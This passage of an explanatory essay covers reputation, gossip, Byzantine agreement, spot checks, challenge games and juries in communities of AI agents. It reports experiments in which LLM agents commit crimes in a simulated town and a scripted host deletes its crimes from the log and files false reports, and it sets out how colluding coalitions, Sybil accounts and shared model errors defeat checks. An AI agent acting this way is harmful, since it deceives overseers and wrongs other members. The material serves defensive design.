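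Under L1 and L7, the population went through a cycle in which unconditional helpers spread among the rule-followers, refusers exploited the helpers, and the rule-followers eventually returned. Only consistent standing competed successfully, and even then the population's cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

Hilbe and colleagues also calculated how a community recovers from a single disagreement if everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. Under stern judging, n agents recover with probability 1 − 1/n, and when they do, it takes on average

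n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − n

interactions. For 100 agents that is about 419, compared with roughly 100 under L1 or L3, which approve of all help. With the simulation's error rate, each interaction among 100 agents would produce four or five new misreadings. Disagreements would therefore arise much faster than the community could settle them.

The agents in this model never talk to one another, which makes agreement harder than in most real communities. How agents meet and learn may also matter. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, made both information and imitation local, and found that the eight rules withstood selfish agents in most scenarios and could keep cooperation high.

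### From disagreement to hostile camps

Disagreement can also divide a community into lasting camps. Suppose the 100 agents are split into two camps of 50, and each agent rates its own camp good and the other bad. When an agent refuses to help someone from the opposite camp, its own camp sees a justified refusal and the other camp sees an injury to a good agent. When it helps a member of its own camp, the other camp sees one bad agent helping another. Under stern judging, everything the agents normally do confirms what both camps already believe. Oishi, Shimada and Ito showed in 2013 that private judgement can sort a population into hostile groups. In the one case in 100 in which stern judging never recovers, the split is extreme, with a single agent on one side and 99 on the other.

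How long the camps last depends on how a rule treats a bad agent that helps another bad agent. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, this help counts as good, so each camp begins to think better of the other as soon as it sees the other's members helping each other. Under the other four rules it counts as bad, and Hilbe and colleagues found that a community may fail to recover from one disagreement under these same four. L4 and L7 still allow a peacemaker to help someone in the other camp and gain a good name there without losing its good name at home, but under stern judging and L8 the peacemaker loses its standing at home and in effect changes sides.

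A community may also share opinions within groups but not between them. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* calls this group-wise monitoring. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin modelled it in 2023 and found that it tends to undermine cooperation unless members deal mostly with their own group.

The importer and the courier help explain why. If each half of the 100-agent community keeps one shared record and misreads 5% of acts, the two records come to disagree, as the two observers did. Under stern judging, an agent is in good standing with its own half about 95% of the time, but with the other half only about 50% of the time. If members deal equally with both halves, they help in a little over 70% of encounters. If nine tenths of their dealings are within their own half, they help in about 90%. Each half therefore has a reason to withdraw from the other, which could end in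 a fork. A Sybil defence based only on links may then shut one half out.

### Gossip and other ways to restore agreement

Gossip can bring private opinions back into agreement. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, had people play a four-round game in which they could contribute to a common pool. Some could send notes about other players to those players' future partners, and some could pay to fine one another. The option to gossip raised contributions and earnings, while the option to fine lowered earnings and had no overall effect on contributions.

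Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much gossip a community needs. In one version of their model, each member repeatedly asks a random peer for its opinion of an agent and adopts that opinion. After T rounds among n members, two members' opinions come from the same original observer with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵀ

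With 100 members and 100 rounds, this probability is 63%. In the other version, each member consults one designated source with probability Q, so two members both hold the source's opinion with probability Q². The two versions have the same effect when these probabilities are equal, which here requires a Q of about 0.8. Peer gossip therefore produces agreement much as a central source would, except that nobody knows in advance whose opinion will spread.

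If members gossiped this much after every act, the importer and the courier would disagree about roughly 5% of agents instead of 50%. Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the minimum gossip needed to keep cooperation stable, which depends on the benefits and costs of helping, the rule for judging and the error rates. But copying opinions adds no evidence. In their model, gossip increases agreement about agents that always help or always refuse, without changing the average opinion of them. Biased gossip can support or undermine cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

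Members who adopt whatever they hear are also easy to manipulate. If one principal controls 40 of the 100 accounts and they all repeat the same lie, an honest member has a 40% chance of hearing it in each round. After five rounds, about 92% of honest members' opinions come from that principal (1 − 0.6⁵). Gossip is safer if members compare it with what they have seen themselves.

Another remedy is for observers to judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. If the translator refused to help the bookkeeper because it believed the bookkeeper was bad, the courier would accept the refusal as justified even though it thought the bookkeeper was good. Disagreement about a recipient would then no longer spread to the donor, and the two observers would disagree about only the 9.5% of agents whose latest act one of them misread. Kawakatsu and colleagues list this "empathetic perspective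 taking" among the mechanisms that could preserve cooperation when opinions are private. But observers must know what the donor believed, and a cheat can always claim it thought its victim was bad. Agents could make that excuse harder to use by recording their opinions before they act.

Observers can also judge an agent on more than one act. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), the successful method is to look at several acts and forgive some bad ones. Lab Manager reports that the researchers summarise this as "look twice, forgive once", and that it was enough to sustain cooperation in their model. Suppose a single look makes a good agent seem bad 20% of the time. If an observer condemns an agent only after two independent bad impressions, the error falls to 4%. This rule is also more lenient towards cheats,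 and one that passes a single look 10% of the time will pass this test 19% of the time.

Schmid and colleagues propose replacing the two standings with graded scores. One misread act then moves an agent's score by only one step, which may not change how others treat that agent.

### What a single verdict costs

The most direct remedy is a public body that judges each act and broadcasts one verdict. If everyone accepts the verdict, the leading eight work as Ohtsuki and Iwasa intended. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* notes that cooperation approaches 100% when a whole population adopts any of the eight. Under stern judging, if the body misreads 5% of acts, about 95% of agents would be in good standing at any time, and donors would help in about 95% of encounters.

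But a shared verdict also spreads any mistake or lie behind it to the whole community. Suppose a coalition in a community of 100 wants to drive out the bookkeeper. When opinions are private, the coalition has to persuade the other members separately, and if 20 members lie about the bookkeeper, the other 80 can still hire it. If a panel of five issues the verdicts, the coalition needs only three seats to make all 100 members refuse the bookkeeper.

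Members' ability to resist a false verdict depends on the rule for judging. Under stern judging, an agent that helps the bookkeeper is judged bad too, so honest members enforce the false verdict on one another. Under L1, L3, L4 or L7, a good agent can help a bad one without losing its standing. Members who doubt the verdict could then keep hiring the bookkeeper and gather evidence that the panel was wrong. These rules would also let members keep trading with real cheats.

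### Reputation and gossip among language-model agents

Language-model agents can explain their opinions in words, and experiments since 2025 have tested whether this helps them cooperate. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents running GPT-4o mini a mixture of selfish and public-spirited preferences. Each agent could write a description of another's reputation, score it from −1 to 1, gossip about it and decide whether to deal with it again. The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment in which the person handling the money could break a promise to share it. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds.

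| Agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Once agents kept reputations, gossip added only two to four percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. There were only 20 agents and they could meet repeatedly, so direct experience gave them most of the information they needed.

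Gossip matters far more when agents never meet the same partner twice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this in a donation game among agents told to maximise their own returns. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did, and the recipient then sent the whole community a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Donors and recipients swapped roles in the next round. If γ is the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now, helping can pay when γb ≥ c, because a donor that gives up c now can expect b next time. With γ at 0.99 and no fixed end to the game, the agents cooperated at these rates:

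| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The results for the last three models varied widely across the five runs. When the agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even if they could gossip. Refusing is rational because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before it.

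This design avoids much of the problem that Hilbe and colleagues found. One witness reports each act and everyone reads the same message, so opinions start close together. Putting the reports in words also helped. Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not tell agents what the digits meant. Even when the meaning was explained, several models did worse with digits than with full messages.

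Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared these messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept refusing, so they still earned more than the colluders. Two colluders are a mild test, though, because an attacker with many accounts could supply most of the messages about an agent that few others had met.

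### A preference for praise

In the energy-saving experiment, about 90% of the agents' gossip was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. They also found that the most discussed agents had the best reputations. Some of the praise was probably deserved, since 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, but language models may also be biased towards praise. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that they expressed more praise, agreement and optimism in simulated group conversations than people did.

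Zhu and colleagues' data on tone are more informative, because they separate gossip about helpers from gossip about refusers. Most models praised agents that helped. The reasoning models mostly criticised donors that refused, while the chat models mainly made neutral comments about them. A community of these chat models would have plenty of information about good conduct but little warning about bad conduct, much as eBay did when buyers were afraid to complain.

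Model agents may also respond less than people to the threat of exclusion. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compared the two in a game that allowed gossip. People's average contribution rose from about 30 to 43 when they could also exclude group members. Across five versions of the model agents, the change ranged from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 5.

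### Group loyalty and the group's verdict

Language-model agents can also form camps. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points between members of both groups for ten rounds. In a separate decision afterwards, each agent could keep points for itself or give them to someone from either group. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 such societies.

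Given a group label but no history, agents typically favoured their own group by about 2 points out of 10. On 11 of the OpenAI models, the ten rounds of history added another 3.5 to 8 points. The agents extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label.

Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. Favouritism almost vanished when the agents saw both groups share evenly. When they saw their own group favour the other, they favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real histories, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a gap of only 0.8 points after the same history. A coalition might therefore be able to split some communities by staging a few rounds of favouritism for others to copy.

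An individual's record can counter this. Chen gave agents a history in which each group favoured itself, except that one member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and one outsider had been generous. With the labels hidden, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group. When Chen showed the labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring their own group. Displaying group membership next to each agent's record may therefore weaken the record's effect in a community.

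The group's public verdicts also influenced the agents. In one experiment, two members of an agent's group mistreated it for five rounds. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group did more to restore the victim's attachment to the group than an apology or repayment did. In another experiment, a member of the group cheated, and agents could give up a point to publicly disown the cheat. On 14 of the models, at least 96% did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3, even though the agents had seen the same evidence.

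## Checking work by repetition, spot checks and challenges

Members who disagree about whom to trust can still settle a dispute if the work has a right answer. Anyone with the 400 invoices and the shipping records can redo the bookkeeper's matches, whatever they think of the bookkeeper or the importer. (A dispute without a checkable answer, such as whether a translation reads well, needs a jury.) But checking takes effort, and the members responsible for it may lie or not bother.

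### How many liars repetition can tolerate

A client that gives the same job to 2f + 1 members can rely on the majority answer if at most f of them get it wrong. A community needs more than 2f + 1 members because its members must also agree with one another, and a liar can tell different members different things.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many members a group needs to reach agreement when some of them are faulty. They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs at least four members to tolerate one and 100 to tolerate 33.

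In the smallest case, three members cannot tolerate one liar. A clerk tells the bookkeeper and the translator whether to accept or reject a piece of work, and each tells the other what it heard. The honest members must make the same decision, and if the clerk is honest, they must follow its instruction.

Suppose the clerk tells the bookkeeper "accept", but the translator reports that the clerk said "reject". If the translator is lying, the clerk is honest and the bookkeeper must accept. If the clerk is lying, it gave the two of them different instructions. The bookkeeper sees the same messages either way, so it has to accept in both cases. But if the clerk is the liar, the translator has heard "reject" from the clerk and "accept" from the bookkeeper. By the same reasoning it must reject, so the two honest members end up with opposite decisions.

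Adding a courier solves the problem. Each of the three recipients now compares the clerk's message with what the other two say they heard, and follows the majority. If one recipient lies, the other two each have two true reports out of three. If the clerk lies, all three recipients are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures remove the limit on traitors. If nobody can forge a message, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. If the clerk sent the bookkeeper and the translator contradictory signed instructions, they could compare them and prove that the clerk had lied. Accounts in agent registries already have cryptographic keys, so signing messages takes little extra work.

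However, members can agree on a wrong answer. The thresholds also apply to accounts rather than owners, so one owner with 34 of the 100 accounts would exceed the limit for unsigned messages. If five members do every job, each job uses five times the resources.

### How often to check

Checking a random sample of jobs costs less. Let g be what a worker gains by cheating if nobody checks the job, and s the stake it loses if somebody does. If the community checks a share p of jobs, cheating earns on average

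(1 − p)g − ps

This is zero or less when

p ≥ g / (g + s)

If an agent can gain 10 by cheating and has a stake of 90, the community has to check a tenth of jobs. If an agent with a $50 stake could steal $2,000, the community would have to check about 98% of them.

The formula assumes that a cheating worker loses its gain when caught. If the worker keeps the gain, the community must check at least g/s of jobs, or 11% in the first example. The worker must also not know which jobs the community will check, so the community should choose them after the worker has handed in the work.

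A check may also miss the cheating. If 30 of the 400 invoice matches are wrong, redoing 40 at random will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only three are wrong, the chance falls to 27%. The community would then have to sample 37% of jobs, instead of 10%, to catch a tenth of the cheating.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tests this kind of deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents, all using a Grok language model. The agents could punch, intimidate or steal from one another and set fire to buildings. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if the offence was reported and proven. Offenders kept what they had gained, so deterrence required punishing at least 38% of offences (80/210). A signed record of every action could prove any accurate report, but agents reported only about a third of offences. The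 expected penalty was therefore about 69 points with the signed record and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained.

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It did not seem to weigh gains against losses. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses. But agents in the signed-record case also read in their prompt that a reported crime would always be proven, so that statement alone may have made the difference.

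### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When a worker disputes the result of a check, a challenge game can settle who is right by narrowing the dispute until only one small step is left to check. This avoids having the whole community redo the job, which takes a lot of computing when the job is large. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) designed such a game in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* for Truebit, a system that lets programs on Ethereum hand large computations to outsiders.

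A solver does the computation and posts the answer. Anyone who has put down a deposit may challenge it. The judges, who in Truebit were the miners then running Ethereum, need to do only tiny calculations.

Suppose the job is to add up 1,000 invoices and the challenger disputes the total. The solver posts its running totals after 100 invoices, 200, 300 and so on. The challenger agrees with the total after 600 but not the one after 700. The solver then posts its totals after 610, 620 and so on, and the challenger first disagrees at 640. In the third round the solver posts every total from 631 to 640, and the challenger first disagrees at 637. The judges add invoice 637 to the agreed total after 636 and see who was right.

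For other computations, the solver posts a hash of the program's entire state at each checkpoint. The hash is built so that the solver can later reveal only the part of the state that the disputed step uses. With c checkpoints a round, a dispute over a computation of t steps takes log t / log c rounds, so with ten checkpoints a round, six rounds narrow a million steps to a single step. A player that misses a deadline loses.

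One honest challenger can defeat a wrong answer however many members support it, which is impossible in a majority vote. But the players must be able to repeat the work exactly. Truebit makes everyone simulate the same simple computer, because a slight difference between two versions of it could make an honest player lose its deposit. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so the game suits the bookkeeper's arithmetic better than its judgement about whether two differently spelled names belong to the same customer.

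The challenge also has to reach the judges. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that if challenges are censored, bogus answers could be accepted, and they assume that nobody can censor individual transactions on Ethereum. In a smaller community, a coalition that controlled the record could keep a challenge out of it until the deadline had passed.

### Why checkers stop checking

A challenge game is useless if nobody looks for errors. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described this problem among cryptocurrency miners and called it the verifier's dilemma. Ethereum's miners raced to earn money by adding the next block of transactions. They were also supposed to check the transactions in other miners' blocks, which earned them nothing and slowed them down.

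*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that miners who skip verification lose their reward if they build on an invalid block that other miners check and reject. The fewer miners check, the smaller this risk. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) concludes that the network may then agree on an incorrect blockchain. According to Teutsch and Reitwießner, the verifier's dilemma led to a split in the Bitcoin blockchain on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

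A job market that pays checkers for the errors they find has a similar problem. If a check costs 1, finding an error pays 50 and a share e of jobs contains an error, a check earns 50e − 1 on average, so checkers break even when 2% of jobs are wrong. If they push errors below 2%, they lose money and stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again.

Combining this with the spot-check formula gives a rough idea of where such a community would settle. With a gain of 10 and a stake of 90, workers cheat if checkers examine fewer than 10% of jobs, and checkers stop if fewer than 2% of jobs are wrong. The community would therefore settle with 2% of jobs wrong and 10% checked, which leaves 1.8% of all jobs wrong and undetected.

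A larger stake does not reduce cheating at this balance point. If the stake rises from 90 to 990, checking 1% of jobs is enough to deter workers, but checkers still need a 2% error rate to break even. The community ends up with less checking and the same amount of cheating. Raising the checkers' reward from 50 to 500 lowers the error rate to 0.2%.

A confiscated stake therefore does more good if some of it goes to the checker who found the error. The checker should not get all of it, because a worker could then cheat, report itself from a second account and get its money back. Truebit gives successful challengers at most half of the solver's deposit.

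Paying for every check, whatever it finds, does not solve the problem either, because a lazy checker can report that everything is fine and collect the fee.

### Planted errors and how to defeat them

Truebit ensures there are always errors to find by making the solver submit a wrong answer on purpose in about one of every thousand tasks. A checker who catches the error wins a jackpot. If a check costs 1, the jackpot has to be at least 1,000 to cover the checks that find nothing. The money comes from a tax on users, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

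The scheme depends on hiding which errors are planted. The solver first commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, by publishing a hash of each. The system then generates the random number that determines which one the solver must present. Half of the randomness comes from a secret number the solver chose earlier, so checkers cannot work out whether an error is planted until they have decided whether to challenge.

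A coalition that learns which errors are planted can defeat the scheme. Suppose the 100-agent community plants errors in two of every 100 jobs and pays 50 for each one found. Honest checkers spend 100 to examine all the jobs and earn 100. A coalition that knows where the errors are can claim them without examining any jobs. If it takes half the rewards, the honest checkers spend 100 to earn 50, and they will stop checking. The coalition's own workers can then cheat on the other 98 jobs.

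In Truebit, the solver is the obvious source of a leak because it knows whether its own error is planted. Zack Lawrence pointed out that a solver could publish its secret number early. Checkers would see that there was no jackpot to win and might not check the answer, so a wrong one could get through. Teutsch and Reitwießner responded with a rule that gives half the solver's deposit to whoever reports such a leak, destroys the other half and hands the task to a new solver. This works against a public announcement, but if the solver tells only its own coalition, nobody outside knows there is a leak to report.

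A checker could use Sybils, or accounts under different names, to claim several shares of a jackpot, so Truebit halves the total payout for each additional challenger. An attacker can exploit this by challenging one planted error from a hundred accounts, which reduces everyone's reward to almost nothing. If honest checkers then leave, the attacker can submit a wrong answer that nobody examines.

Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that enough checkers will remain if they choose tasks at random and the tax supports enough of them. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that none of them picks a particular task is less than 1%. But this assumes they keep checking after the attacker has spoiled their rewards.

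### Copies of one model

Replication and spot checks also assume that checkers don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 100 agents run on the same language model. They may have 40 honest owners, but if the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, all 40 could approve the same wrong match. Without signatures, a group of 100 can tolerate at most 33 faulty members, and adding signatures would not make the shared answer correct.

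*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often one model agrees with itself. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times, choosing from four options. For 77% of the questions, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Where the majority was wrong, asking more copies of the model would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

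Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using better models may therefore reduce errors without making the checks more independent.

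A model's name also doesn't reliably show whether it is independent of other models. Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k checkers have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

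k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. The formula gives the following values for other panels:

| Checkers | Votes if errors are independent | Votes at a correlation of 0.391 | Votes if all make identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
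| 9 | 9 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 1 |

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel also provided only about as much information as two independent votes in a separate test, where the models chose the better of two answers.

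A benchmark of Colombian law suggests that challenges can make better use of a mixed group than votes can. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct minority answer, while a challenge game can let one correct member win if the judges can check the answer step by step. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, though, and a member that was only guessing might not risk a deposit on a challenge.

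Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families achieves so little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, the two checkers would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims. In the study, the share that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%). With another way of reading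 the verdicts, the share was higher for different-family pairs (8.9%, against 8.4%). The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they shared a family, so a community may gain more from an accurate second checker than from an unrelated one.

The same study offers a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. Both checkers judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

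### One record-keeper or several

Accurate checkers are little use if the record keeper can ignore or alter their findings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing the ten agents in their simulated town among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and C had Anchor and three others. The rules were now meant to block all crimes, and any that got through could still lead to a report and a sanction.

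In the single-host version, C ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the shared version, each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record. An agent's action took effect only if the other two organisations accepted it, and a report against the agent succeeded only if those two found the crime in their records.

The researchers then scripted C to cheat. C let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and filed a false report against a random agent of A or B every four hours of game time. They ran each version five times with an honest C and five times with a cheating one.

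| Record | C's conduct | Crimes committed | Crimes blocked | False reports upheld | Wrongful sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single host | Honest | 0 | 69 | None filed | 0 |
| Single host | Cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 | 55 |
| Shared | Honest | 0 | 88 | None filed | 0 |
| Shared | Cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 | 0 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents in its own organisation. Agents filed 42 genuine complaints, 15 of them from C's own agents, and the host upheld none. The agents of A and B did not adapt as the researchers had expected. They kept filing complaints, 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents. A community cannot count on agents like these to notice that a host is dishonest and replace it.

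The success of the shared record is less surprising, because C's script could not let a crime through when the rules required both A and B to accept it. The experiment confirms that the software enforced those rules against the cheats C tried. But C never tried refusing a legitimate action by A or B, although the rules gave every organisation a veto over the others' agents. If B had joined C, the two might also have convicted A's agents by both reporting crimes that never happened.

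All the agents ran on the same model and could not attack the record-keeping software. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that software and all three designed its rule system, but they registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published every result.

### Scores anyone can recompute

Several proposals from 2026 apply the same idea to reputation, so that members need not take a host's word for a score. *RepuLink* (2026) links each score to the computation that produced it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes storing the result of every check along with the task, method, date and strength of the check. An agent would have a separate record for each kind of work, and strong checks would count for more.

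In one of the proposal's examples, a client needs a security audit. One agent has fixed 500 bugs with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners checked its ten security jobs. Another has done 30 audits with an 85% success rate, all checked by experts. A single overall score would favour the first agent, while the detailed record favours the second. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and it leaves open how to measure the strength of a check.

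*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) applies recomputation to a community's admission rules. Anyone could download the published data and check whether five conditions hold. At full scale, at least 101 organisations from at least four independent groups would have to participate. No organisation could hold more than 10% of the voting weight, and no group more than 33%. In addition, 31 days would have to pass without a valid objection.

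The trust scores in Kroehl's system still come from a registry that one company runs. The registry had only dozens of agents. Kroehl, who works for the company, says the registry's defences against Sybils are untested under attack.

Those defences treat two organisations as part of the same group if their endorsers overlap by 80% or more. If overlap means the number of shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers, two accounts with ten endorsers each and nine in common overlap by 82%. With eight in common, they overlap by 67% and count as independent. An attacker with a few spare endorsers could therefore make its accounts look like separate groups, though each account would also have to pass the registry's other Sybil tests.

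Recomputing a score can expose a host that misapplies its own formula. If the bookkeeper has 20 public ratings that add up to 92, anyone can confirm that its average is 4.6. If the ratings are also signed and several members hold copies, the host cannot change or delete one unnoticed. But if the bookkeeper's owner wrote 15 of them from other accounts, everyone who repeats the calculation still gets 4.6.

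Every client of the ERC-8004 registries can already calculate its own scores, but this did not keep out the suspicious feedback that Xiong and colleagues found. The standard also has an interface for requesting independent verification of an agent's work, as *AgentValve* explains.

Basing scores on checks instead of opinions makes lying harder, but an agent and its checker can collude. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and having a second checker confirm important results. If both checkers are copies of the same model, they might still approve the same error, and their approvals would be recorded as two independent checks.

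In the simulated town, a crime was a command to the software, so the shared record contained the act itself. Most communities lack this advantage. In the invoice job, the record contains only documents about events elsewhere. If somebody forged a shipping record, every honest checker would match the invoice to the same forged document and confirm that the bookkeeper had done the job correctly.

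## Juries and votes on what is true

If a shipping record is forged, matching invoices to it more carefully will not expose the forgery. Somebody has to weigh other evidence, such as whether the goods arrived, and decide whom to believe. Somebody also has to make a judgement when a client and a translator disagree about whether a translation reads well. A community without a manager can put these disputes to a vote of all members or to a jury. A jury takes up less of everyone's time, but a coalition needs only a handful of votes to win.

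### Drawing jurors by lot

Choosing jurors at random prevents a coalition from picking its friends, but by chance some juries will still have a coalition majority. If a coalition has c of the N members, the chance that a jury of n contains exactly k of them is

C(c, k) × C(N − c, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b members from a. Adding up the results for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the coalition controls the jury. In the 100-agent community, the chances are:

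| Coalition | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.75% | 0.015% |
| 30 | 15.8% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 31.4% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries work very well against small coalitions. Going from 5 jurors to 21 cuts a 20-member coalition's chance of holding a jury majority from about one in 19 to one in 6,600. The same change only halves the chance for a coalition of 40, and makes no difference for a coalition of 50, which is half the members. Once a coalition has more than half the members, a larger jury raises its chance.

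These odds are for a single case, but a coalition that can bring unlimited accusations can keep trying. A coalition of 20 has a better than even chance of controlling at least one of the first 13 juries if each jury has 5 members. With juries of 21, it would need about 4,600 attempts for the same chance.

The table also assumes that honest jurors always vote correctly. If a forged record would fool 7 of the 70 honest members, a coalition of 30 effectively has 37 votes, and its chance of winning a majority on a jury of 11 rises from 6.6% to 17%.

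Requiring more than a simple majority makes wrongful convictions rarer. If a conviction takes 8 of 11 votes, a coalition of 40 can convict an innocent member in about 2% of cases, compared with 23.5% under a simple majority. But the coalition then needs only four jurors to block the conviction of one of its own members, and it will have at least four on 72% of juries.

### How expulsions lead to a takeover

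When juries can expel members, each wrongful expulsion makes the next one easier to obtain. In a community of 100, a coalition of 45 makes up half the membership once it gets ten honest agents expelled. In general, a coalition of c members in a community of N reaches half after N − 2c such expulsions, so in the same community a coalition of 30 needs 40 and a coalition of 20 needs 60.

With juries of 11, the coalition of 45 controls 36% of juries at first and 50% after ten expulsions. If failed accusations carry no penalty, it needs about 24 accusations on average to achieve those ten expulsions. A coalition of 20 would need about 133 to achieve its first.

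This becomes much harder if the community expels the accuser whenever a jury rejects the charge, as the Backfire mechanism did with false reports. The coalition of 45 then loses members almost twice as fast as it removes honest ones, and its chance of ever reaching half the community falls below 2%. But an honest member who makes a true accusation before a jury the coalition controls is also expelled.

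The community could instead require a fixed number of votes from the whole membership, such as 51, for any expulsion. A coalition of 45 could never reach 51 on its own, however many members left. But if enough members left for ordinary reasons, the community could no longer expel anyone.

### Robots that vote one another out

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests expulsion by vote in a simulated swarm. The robots wander over a floor of black and white tiles and pool their estimates of the share of white tiles, which is actually 25%. Some robots are simple liars that always report 0%, while others are subtle liars that report 9 percentage points below the swarm's average, just inside the 10-point limit of an earlier detection method.

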